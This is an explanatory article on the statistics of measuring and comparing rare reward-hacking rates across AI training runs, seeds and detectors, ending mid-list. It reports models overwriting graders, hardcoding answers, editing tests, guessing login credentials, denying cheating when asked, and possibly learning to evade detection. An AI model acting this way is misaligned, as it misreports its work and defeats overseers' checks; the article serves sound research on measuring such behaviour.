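# Statistical power for comparing rare agentic behaviors across training runs and seeds

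## What is being compared, and how rare are the behaviors?

In environment exploitation, an AI model scores well on a task by using a flaw in the task, its tests or its grader instead of doing the task. Researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming. It is one form of agentic behavior, in which a model acts over several steps toward an outcome, sometimes in ways its designers did not intend. Developers train language models by several quite different methods, and safety researchers want to know whether some produce more exploitation than others. This is hard to test because the behavior may appear in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, and two models trained with the same recipe can exploit at very different rates.

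METR, a nonprofit that tests large AI companies' models, describes one case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was given the task of solving programming-contest problems in Rust. It wrote a generator that returned the same minimal program for every problem, then overwrote the function that the scoring script calls to check programs so that it always reported success. The first replacement failed because the script expected a different type of function, so o3 traced the error and wrote a second version. The measured accuracy was 1.0.

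This is hard to explain as a misreading of the task. In another case, o3 copied the correct answer from the grader's memory instead of computing it. METR asked o3 ten times whether that plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

### Reward, imitation and distillation

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In the common policy-gradient form, each attempt y at a task x pushes the model's parameters in the direction A · ∇ log π(y | x). Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y, and the advantage A is the reward for y minus a baseline, such as the average reward of other attempts at the same task. The formula does not depend on how the attempt earned its reward. If honest attempts average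 0.3 and overwriting the grader earns 1.0, the overwrite has an advantage of 0.7, and the update makes it more likely. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this strengthening "almost tautologically true".

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on tasks paired with finished outputs. It raises the probability of each output token by token, by minimizing −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the task and yₜ is the next token, a word or part of a word. The model doesn't attempt the tasks itself during this training, so it cannot discover an exploit that no example contains. It can still copy exploits from the examples and learn other kinds of shortcuts. Rogero gives the example of a supervised model for detecting pneumonia in chest scans, which learned to recognize scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases.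 This is very different from patching a grader, but it shows that models trained without reward can also game a measure.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by another model, the teacher. These examples often include the teacher's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before an answer, and the student model learns to produce similar working. Developers commonly keep only the traces whose answers a grader marks correct. This filter introduces a little reward optimization, because traces that exploit flaws in the grader also pass.

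Researchers compare these methods because imitation favors outputs that look like the examples, while reward favors whatever leads to the rewarded outcome. If optimizing for outcomes gives a model a general habit of pursuing them, whether or not the means are permitted, then a reward-trained model should exploit its environment more than an equally capable model that only imitated. METR explains o3's conduct in a similar way, noting that the test environments it used probably resemble those where models train for high scores more than those where they train to follow instructions. However, the teacher has usually been through reinforcement learning itself, and its traces may transfer the habit to the student. The comparison therefore measures what training the student with reward adds to whatever the teacher passed on.

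Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a real instance of faulty reward. A small share of the training tasks opened on a login screen without supplying a password, and models that guessed credentials such as "admin" got further and received more reward. Anthropic then built a test with similar login screens in environments that had not had this flaw. The model tried to guess credentials in 100% of attempts, as did every other production Claude model tested. Because the comparison included no model trained without such tasks, it cannot show how much of the guessing they caused.

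### Episodes, runs and seeds

A training regime specifies a starting model, data, an algorithm, settings, and any reward. A training run carries out the regime once and produces one trained model. An arm consists of all the runs under one regime in a comparison, so a study with five reinforcement-learning runs and five distillation runs has two arms and ten models. Each model then attempts a set of tasks. Each attempt at one task is an episode, which the researchers label as showing the behavior or not. A model that shows environment exploitation in x of n episodes has a measured exploit rate of x/n.

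Defining one attempt takes care when a model remembers earlier attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in text games, such as a hidden file with the answer, so that software could detect every use of them. Models played several games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. The researchers counted the whole sequence as one unit, positive if an exploit occurred in any game, because models often found the exploit only after a few games. The results also support this choice. Once a model had used an exploit in a sequence, it almost always used it again, so ten such games are closer to one observation than to ten.

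The seed is the number that initializes a training program's random number generator. It determines the order of the training data and, in reinforcement learning, the random draws used to sample each token of the model's attempts. If an exploit appears once in a thousand attempts, chance determines how early in a run the model first produces it and is rewarded for it. This is one reason runs with different seeds can produce very different models.

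Two runs with the same seed can still diverge. Graphics processors (GPUs) add up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can change between executions. Computer arithmetic rounds after each addition, so the order affects the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because the format has no 257 and rounds down both times, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Training programs usually keep more digits in their sums, which makes the discrepancy smaller but does not remove it. Eventually a tiny difference changes which of two tokens is chosen. The attempt then takes a different course and earns a different reward, and the next update changes the model differently. Reinforcement learning often adds a second source of divergence because many machines generate attempts at once and an update may use whichever finish first. Programmers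 can force a fixed order for much of this, but that slows training somewhat. Otherwise, a repeat under the same seed is only partly independent of the first run, since both share the data order and the early random draws.

### How rare, and on which tasks?

The rate of a rare behavior can vary widely between tasks, as METR's 2025 figures show. An early version of o3 exploited its environment in 0.7% of runs across HCAST, a broad suite of software tasks, but in every attempt at one task in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Exploitation was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST, which puts the RE-Bench rate above 30%. METR suggested several reasons: the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, the tasks may be harder, and the software around the model was different. The 0.7% may be too low, because METR's detection methods can miss exploits.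 METR tested two methods, a screen for suspiciously high scores and a second model reading the transcripts, on the same set of runs from an older model. Of the five exploits found, two were caught by both methods, two only by the reading model, and one only by the screen.

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a similar split within a single benchmark. Its coding agents worked in a folder that contained the tests used to grade them, and they could edit those tests. On 145 clearly stated problems, three commercial agents wrote the expected answers into their code or altered the tests 0.7% to 2.1% of the time, or on one to three problems per agent. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid solutions, the agents hardcoded answers 22% to 44% of the time.

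Different exploits do not even put models in the same order. Roth and colleagues ran twelve models through their games, and four of them show how far the order can change:

| Share of game sequences with the exploit | Reads hidden answer | Uses bug in game code | Reads opponent's instructions | Edits opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
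| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60.0% | 5.7% |

These samples are small (the bug column comes from five games, with five sequences each), but a gap as large as the one between 0% and 56% is very unlikely to be noise.

Published rates for more recent models range from hundredths of a percent to tens of percent. Anthropic screened training episodes of Mythos 5.1 in a large family of coding environments and found cheating that earned reward in about 0.06% of them, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts were much more common, and on the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, the classifier flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model. On new computer-use tasks, Mythos 5.1 reward hacked about 15% of the time. Anthropic sampled episodes throughout training, not only from the finished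 model, so the 0.06% is not quite an exploit rate as defined above.

Outside evaluators mostly report higher rates, on tasks that offer more temptation to cheat. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results for five models on hacking exercises. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%), while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%. Most of the models did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Rates can also vary widely for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 is in the group with 0.12% to 0.44% rewarded cheating in Anthropic's training environments, but it attempted to cheat in about 80% of its tries at early tasks from the MirrorCode benchmark, a METR result that Rogero cites.

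The newest models may cheat less. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covered a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, released that November, cheated in almost none of its attempts in nearly every environment of a benchmark built to tempt models. Two environments raised its average to about 10%, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. But in one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut its rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice's results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they fit METR's (2026)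 concern that a fall in visible misconduct among GPT-5.6 Sol's successors could mean that models have learned to evade detection.

Prompts and auditing also affect the measured rates of cheating for other models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under the ordinary prompt. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, had found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a similar benchmark. Part of that gap comes from the different denominators, passes and logs. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt included the sternest of Kouremetis's warnings.

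The choice of denominator matters most for the rarest events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found four cases of Claude models breaking into real outside systems, or one in 120 million. In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to do this. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed internet access was possible, and it found three of the four cases, or one in 47,000.

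An exploit rate is an average over a set of tasks. If task k makes up a share wₖ of the episodes and the model exploits it at rate pₖ, the overall rate is Σ wₖpₖ, and a few tasks that are easy to exploit can account for nearly all of it. Two arms are comparable only if their models face the same tasks in the same proportions, with the same prompts and labeling rule.

### Three questions that sound alike

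GPT-5.4's rate of 14.1% estimates how often that particular trained model shows the behavior on the tasks tested. Because the model is fixed, chance enters only through the episodes, and running enough of them brings the measured rate as close as needed to the model's true rate on those tasks. This estimate may be all someone needs to decide whether to release that model.

How often models from a training regime show the behavior is the average of the true rates over all the runs that the regime could produce, and one model is a single draw from those runs. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run gives a model with an exploit rate of 0.9%, a distillation run gives one with 0.3%, and researchers collect 100,000 episodes from each. The two models almost certainly differ. But if another seed of the reinforcement-learning regime would have given 0.2%, the study has found a difference between two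 runs that may not hold between the regimes. A million more episodes from the same two models would not show how much the rate varies between seeds.

Showing that a kind of training raises the rate in general takes still more evidence, because a difference that holds up over many seeds has still been shown for only one starting model, one reward and one collection of tasks. Reinforcement learning with leaky graders is a different regime from reinforcement learning with well-audited ones, and there is no reason to expect the same exploit rate from both. When Anthropic audited its computer-use environments, it found that around half either rewarded exploits or made them possible, and it withdrew those from future runs. Mythos 5.1 and the earlier models Anthropic compared it with were each trained on a different mix of environments, and Anthropic notes that some of the difference in rates may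 come from the environments and not from the models. A general claim about reinforcement learning would need several regimes of each kind, with several runs of each.

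## How many episodes does it take to measure a rare behavior in one model?

Suppose a trained model has a true exploit rate p on some collection of tasks. Researchers draw n tasks at random, let the model attempt each one once, and label every episode correctly. The number of episodes with an exploit, x, then follows the binomial distribution, so the probability of exactly x such episodes is C(n, x) · pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x episodes out of n. The measured rate x/n has a within-run variance of p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one.

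At a true rate of 0.5%, 1,000 episodes give a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, nearly half the rate itself. For a small rate p and n episodes, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of cases. Measuring a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 expected cases, or about 9,600 episodes at a rate of 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%.

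### Intervals for a handful of cases

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in 95% of studies. The usual interval is x/n ± 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated using the measured rate in place of the true rate p. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for language-model evaluations with many questions. The formula fails when there are few cases. If the true rate is 0.1%, 37% of studies with 1,000 episodes will contain no cases, and the formula then gives an interval from 0% to 0%.

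The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the measured rate. It contains every p that satisfies |x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p, with z = 1.96 and r = x/n, gives the limits

[r + z²/2n ± z · √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, uses binomial probabilities directly. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more cases would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer would. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it somewhat wide. Wilson intervals contain the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, but less than 95% of the time at some rates.

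| Cases in 1,000 episodes | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 5 | 0.06% to 0.94% | 0.21% to 1.17% | 0.16% to 1.16% |
| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

Published rates look much less precise with these intervals attached. Gabor and colleagues tested three commercial agents on clearly stated problems. The lowest rate was 0.7% (one case in 145), with an exact interval from 0.02% to 3.8%. The highest was 2.1% (three cases), with an interval from 0.4% to 5.9%, so the data are too imprecise to rank the agents.

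If a model shows no cases in n independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A model with rate p produces no cases in n episodes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because −ln 0.05 = 2.996. For 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 0.3%. (The table has 0.37% because a two-sided interval puts only 2.5% at each end.) If the true rate is 0.1%, researchers need ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or about 3,000 episodes, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With 1,000 episodes, the chance is 63%.

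### Comparing two models

Two measurements of the same model can differ by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, had 40 model configurations answer the same 180 questions about self-interest twice. The two measured rates for each configuration typically differed by about 3 points, although the true difference was zero. Researchers comparing two models have to distinguish a real difference from this kind of noise.

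Let the true rates be p₁ and p₂, with a difference of δ, and let each model attempt n tasks drawn separately. The variances add, so the measured difference has the standard error

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

A test at 5% significance reports a difference when the measured one is larger than 1.96 SE in either direction. Measured differences scatter around δ in a roughly normal distribution, and 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. The test therefore has 80% power when δ = 1.96 SE + 0.84 SE = 2.8 SE. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

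n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ².

| True rates | Episodes per model | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | 770 | 8 and 23 |
| 0.3% and 0.9% | 2,600 | 8 and 23 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 | 23 and 47 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

The number of cases needed depends almost entirely on the ratio of the rates. At any low rate, detecting a doubling takes about 24 cases in one model and 47 in the other, so halving both rates doubles the number of episodes needed. If the newest models cheat less, as in the report that Cawley covered, comparing them will take more episodes. Raising the power to 90% adds a third to every figure. Fisher's exact test, a safer choice when there are few cases, adds roughly a tenth. These figures leave out between-run variance, so they apply to the two models being compared and not to the training regimes that produced them.

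Common evaluation sizes are too small to detect small changes in rare behaviors. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. With 1,000 independent episodes per model, an exploit rate of 1% would have to rise to about 2.7% before the test had 80% power. Kaplan opens by asking whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% is real. Detecting that rise would take about 4,050 answers per model according to the formula. Kaplan's own test of self-interest collects 360, which at those rates would contain about one misaligned answer before the change and three after.

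Even when a behavior is less rare, a few hundred episodes per model may not be enough to tell two models apart. The AI Security Institute's rates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 475 runs each, differ by 1.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is 2.2 points if the runs are independent.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Researchers often have fewer tasks than the table calls for, so they let the model attempt each task many times. These attempts are not independent draws from the collection. If one attempt at a task ends in an exploit, the task is probably easy to exploit, so the next attempt at it is more likely than average to end the same way.

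Let pₖ be the model's exploit rate on task k. The variance of a single episode's label splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(pₖ) + E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)].

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise, because it comes from which tasks the researchers happened to draw, and the second prediction noise, because it comes from the model acting differently on different attempts at one task. With T tasks and m attempts at each, the measured rate has variance

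Var(pₖ)/T + E[pₖ(1 − pₖ)]/(Tm).

Extra attempts shrink only the prediction noise.

For example, suppose a model exploits 2% of the tasks in a collection on half its attempts and never exploits the others. Its overall rate is 1%. With 1,000 tasks attempted once each, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points. With 100 tasks attempted ten times each, it is 0.73 points, which is only as precise as about 180 independent episodes. Even a million attempts at the same 100 tasks would leave a standard error of 0.70 points, because the sample might contain no exploitable tasks or five. Adding new tasks therefore reduces the standard error far more than repeating the same ones. If the claim is only about those 100 tasks, the error from sampling tasks disappears and the standard error with ten attempts each is about 0.22 points.

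Repeated attempts at the same tasks also affect the rule of three. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and no exploits occur. If the model exploits a given task either always or never, the 1,000 episodes carry no more information than 100. The upper bound on the exploit rate across the wider collection of tasks is then 3%, rather than the 0.3% that would apply if all 1,000 episodes were independent.

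Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which accounts for such grouping. In its simplest form, researchers subtract the overall rate from every label, add up the results within each task, square each task's total, sum the squares, take the square root, and divide by n. Squaring gives extra weight to tasks with many exploits, because their totals are large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that clustering by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On another reading test, RACE-H, the increase was only 10%, so researchers need to estimate the correction from their own data.

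Researchers can instead use the cluster bootstrap. They draw whole tasks at random with replacement, recompute the rate, repeat this thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, uses 10,000 such draws for one of its analyses, and *RH-Detect* (2026), which compares detectors of reward hacking, resamples by prompt. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons. Neither method is reliable for rare exploits when only a few tasks contain all the cases. If two of 100 tasks contain them all, 13% of the bootstrap draws will include neither task. Resampling also cannot show the effect of exploitable tasks that were not in the study's sample.

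The right cluster may also be larger than a task. METR saw o3 cheat on several tasks in one family, all variants of each other. Counting these tasks as separate clusters would overstate the evidence.

### Giving both models the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually exploitable sample of tasks raises both models' rates, so part of the sampling error cancels when their rates are subtracted. This reduces the variance of the difference by 2 · Cov(p₁ₖ, p₂ₖ)/T, where p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ are the models' rates on task k and T is the number of tasks. Researchers get this reduction by computing the difference on each task and then the standard error of their mean.

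Continuing the example, suppose a second model exploits the same 2% of tasks a quarter of the time, for an overall rate of 0.5%. With one attempt per task, detecting the difference takes about 4,700 tasks per model if the models face separate samples and 3,100 if they share one. Ten attempts per task reduce this to 660 tasks but require 6,600 episodes per model, so repeats make sense when good tasks are scarcer than computing time. Testing both models on the same tasks helps little if they exploit quite different ones, as several of the models Roth and colleagues tested seem to.

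Wang measured the size of these gains in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models on many evaluations. For two models of similar accuracy A, the variance of the paired difference was usually close to A(1 − A), half of what independent samples would give. Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging several attempts per question helped a lot. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

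The gain was larger still for two closely related models. On the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared training curves that started from the same checkpoint and found that the data standard error was about one sixth of the prediction standard error. With 36 attempts per task, the prediction standard error would fall to the size of the data standard error, and the total standard error would be √2/6, or about 24%, of the prediction standard error with a single attempt.

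Wang's data cover only correct answers, and exploitation may behave differently. Wang's theoretical model for the spread of question difficulty divides the variance equally between data noise and prediction noise, as does the example of the 2% of tasks. But o3 exploited one RE-Bench task in every attempt. If exploitation usually works like that, each pₖ is close to 0 or 1, there is little prediction noise, and repeated attempts at the same task add little precision. A small pilot with several attempts per task would show which case applies.

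Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes a model's outputs less random) to reduce prediction noise, because this changes the behavior under study and can increase data noise. The risk is greater for rare actions. At temperature zero a model always takes its most probable next token, so an exploit that it would otherwise try once in ten attempts at a task may never appear.

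### When the labels are wrong

Reading thousands of long transcripts is slow, so researchers usually rely on a detector, often another language model with instructions to look for cheating. Suppose it catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of clean episodes. The flagged rate is then

q = sp + f(1 − p).

If s = 80%, f = 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, then 50 of 10,000 episodes contain an exploit. The detector flags 40 of them, along with about 100 of the 9,950 clean episodes. So 29% of the flagged episodes contain an exploit, and the flagged rate of 1.4% is almost three times the true rate. These error rates are realistic. On contest programming problems, Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 as a judge missed two of 12 exploits and wrongly flagged three of 296 other runs, though they checked only some of the unflagged runs by hand.

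Detector errors also make comparisons harder. For true rates of 0.5% and 1%, the flagged rates are 1.40% and 1.79%, so the difference is smaller and the noise is larger. Putting the flagged rates into the sample-size formula gives about 15,800 episodes per model instead of 4,700. False alarms cause most of the increase, since they alone would raise the requirement to about 11,000, while missed cases alone would raise it to about 5,800. For true rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the same detector raises the requirement from 23,500 episodes per model to about 278,000.

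If researchers know s and f, they can solve the equation for the true rate: p = (q − f)/(s − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) builds on this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. It removes the bias but does not restore the lost precision, and for rare behaviors it depends on knowing f extremely well. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how uncertainty about the detector enters a test of a model's failure rate. In the notation used here, it adds

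p² · s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)² · f(1 − f)/n₀

to the variance of the flagged rate, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of real cases and clean episodes that people labeled to calibrate the detector. At p = 0.5%, even 20 labeled exploits are enough to make the first term negligible, with a standard error of about 0.04 points. But 300 labeled clean episodes leave an error of 0.57 points from the second term, more than the rate itself. Reducing that to 0.1 points takes almost 10,000 labeled clean episodes.

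*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) ran into this problem when it applied the correction to a film catalog with only three labels of the relevant kind, and three of four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carries the uncertainty through to the final interval. In each bootstrap draw, it resamples the clusters, samples new values of the detector's two error rates from binomial distributions, and applies the correction again. This would work for exploit rates too, with tasks as the clusters, though at a rate of 0.5% the interval would often be very wide, reflecting the real uncertainty.

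A low flagged rate can come from a poor detector. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that found only about a fifth of known defect patterns in a transaction agent's conversations, and warns that a near-zero flagged rate from such a judge is almost no evidence about the true rate. If a detector catches a fraction s of cases and flags none in 1,000 episodes, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/(1,000s) on the true rate. That is 1.5% for a detector that catches a fifth of cases, compared with 0.3% for one that catches them all.

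### Reviewing flags and sampling the rest

Reading every flagged episode is the easiest way to correct for a detector's false alarms. In METR's November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a detector flagged 27 of 385 runs, and reviewers confirmed 14 of them as reward hacking. The review lowered the measured rate from 7.0% to 3.6% of all runs. If review removes all false alarms, comparing rates of 0.5% and 1% takes about 5,800 episodes per model instead of 15,800, and reviewers would have to read only about 190 flags across both models.

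Reviewing flags cannot recover cases that the detector missed. METR's detector had caught 95% of known reward hacks by other models, but people had already found those, and it may do worse on kinds that nobody has noticed. METR's earlier comparison of its high-score screen with a monitoring model gives a more independent check, since each method missed exploits that the other caught. The screen found three exploits and the monitoring model found four, including two that both found. If the methods miss cases independently, the capture-recapture estimate used in wildlife surveys gives a total of 3 × 4/2 = 6 exploits, compared with the five actually found. With such small numbers the true total could easily be higher, and it would also be higher if both methods tend to miss the same subtle cases. High scores are also a poor screen for attempted exploits. When METR read every o3 run in three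 families of RE-Bench tasks, it found far more exploitation than the screen had, because many attempts had failed.

To close the remaining gap, people must also read a random sample of unflagged episodes. The corrected count is the number of confirmed flags plus the number of unflagged episodes times the fraction of the sample that contains the behavior. In the example with 10,000 episodes, reviewers confirm 40 of about 140 flags. They then read 1,000 of the 9,860 unflagged episodes and expect to find one exploit, which implies about ten among all the unflagged episodes and gives the correct total of 50. But they would also be quite likely to find none or two, which would make the total 40 or 60. Small samples are almost useless for this correction. OpenAI gave METR the 15 traces of o3's private reasoning that a classifier scored highest out of 2,752, and ten random ones from the rest. Even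 if all ten were clean, as many as 26% of the rest could have contained reward hacking. Reviewers can reduce the reading needed by sampling more of the unflagged episodes with high detector scores and giving each of those less weight in the estimate, which is a form of importance sampling.

Reviewers sometimes cannot decide whether an episode counts because the definition of the behavior is unclear. In METR's tests, agents often looked for contest answers that they wrongly believed were stored in their environment. METR counted this as reward hacking but noted that it may not be cheating. In the study by Gabor and colleagues, Claude Code hardcoded answers on 2.1% of the clearly stated problems and wrote solutions that worked only for some inputs on another 20.7%. Including the second group raises the rate elevenfold, so researchers need to decide what counts before they see the results.

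Errors that affect both models equally matter less in a comparison. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. False alarms also cancel if both models have the same false-alarm rate, but models trained in different ways may not. Detectors can mistake an honest failure for cheating, which is why *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports false alarms separately for honest failures and honest successes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of honest failures and 0.2% of honest successes. A model that fails half its tasks would be falsely flagged in 1.1% of episodes, and a model that fails a fifth of them would be falsely flagged in 0.56%. The weaker model would appear to exploit more even if neither exploits at all, and collecting more episodes would only make this false difference more statistically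 significant.

Reading all the flags removes that error, but it doesn't help if one model's exploits are harder to spot. Some evidence suggests that labels are less reliable for some models than for others. In *BAITBENCH*, two judges agreed on 97.8% of GPT-5.4's runs but only 91.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. If a detector catches 80% of one model's exploits and 40% of another's, the first model will appear to exploit twice as often even when the true rates are equal, so reviewers also need to read a sample of unflagged episodes from each model.

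## How much do models trained with the same recipe differ?

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and compared the groups as if each came from a different algorithm. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), which shows how much two groups of five can differ when only the seed changes. But one split is weak evidence of how often such comparisons mislead, because there are 126 ways to split ten runs like this, and about six of them should pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

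Those runs trained small networks from scratch. Language models have already been trained extensively before reinforcement learning starts, and how much their results vary between runs depends heavily on what researchers measure.

### Average task success is often steady

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang et al., 2026) reports three reinforcement learning runs of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent, all starting from the same checkpoint. The runs were not exact replicates, since one used a different learning rate and the researchers saved the models at different steps. Even so, average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the core benchmarks (standard deviation 0.8 points) and from 26.5% to 28.5% on a second group (standard deviation 1.0 points). One model's scores on most individual benchmarks changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points when it was tested again, so much of the spread between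 runs probably comes from evaluation rather than training.

Averaging over benchmarks hides some variation. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the three models scored 13.5%, 8.6% and 12.4%. The stability may also hold only for part of training. The main run's reward peaked at about 0.51 and later collapsed to 0.14. Raoof and colleagues treat the three models as evidence about the period before the collapse.

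In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found even less variation. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to carry out machine-learning projects, using two reward schemes with three seeds each. With a reward for the final result alone, three models succeeded in 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of 250 episodes. With a reward that also scored each tool call, the other three succeeded in 69.2%, 68.0% and 68.8%. The standard deviations across seeds were 1.0 and 0.6 points, although sampling alone would produce about 3 points if the 250 episodes were independent. But the episodes were ten attempts at each of 25 tasks, and the models probably solve most tasks either nearly always or nearly never, which would limit the variation between runs. All six runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the results exclude any variation that fine-tuning would have added.

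Fine-tuning can add a lot of variation between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times with different seeds, which changed only the order of the data and the starting values of the weights that fine-tuning added. The models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. They always chose the most probable next token, so the 7.7-point range comes from training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated the sampling error of such a test at ±3.4 points and the variation from training at roughly twice that. The range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured in single runs, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

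Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. For three of Yu and colleagues' runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the same calculation gives an interval from 0.5 to 6.3, so the two studies do not clearly disagree. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which looks doubtful for the Greek models. Two of them scored within 0.2 points of each other, while the third left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Yet all three reasoned in Greek equally consistently, so models can look nearly identical on one measure and differ greatly on another.

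### A recipe with two outcomes

Runs can differ much more in how they exploit their environment. *Steering RL Training* (2025) studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The training program graded each solution by calling run_tests(), a function that held the test cases. The model could replace this function by defining its own run_tests() in its answer, and so pass without solving the problem. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention this loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B used the loophole or tried to in only 0.09% of its attempts.

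Each training run lasted 200 steps. At every step the model made 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each of 16 problems, for a total of 51,200 rollouts per run. A run took about three hours, and the more expensive kind cost about $60, so the researchers could afford three seeds per condition.

When nothing was done to prevent it, the models began exploiting the loophole regularly within about 80 to 100 steps. In about 79% of attempts on held-out problems, the finished models passed only because they replaced the tests. In another 14%, they solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. Models trained on the same problems with the loophole closed replaced the tests in about 0% of attempts.

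The researchers then added monitors that flagged exploits during training. In penalty runs, a flagged attempt lost its reward for passing the tests. In screening runs, the program left flagged attempts out of the update. The monitors were:

- a check against the true labels
- the same check with errors added on purpose
- a probe that read the model's internal activations
- another language model acting as a judge

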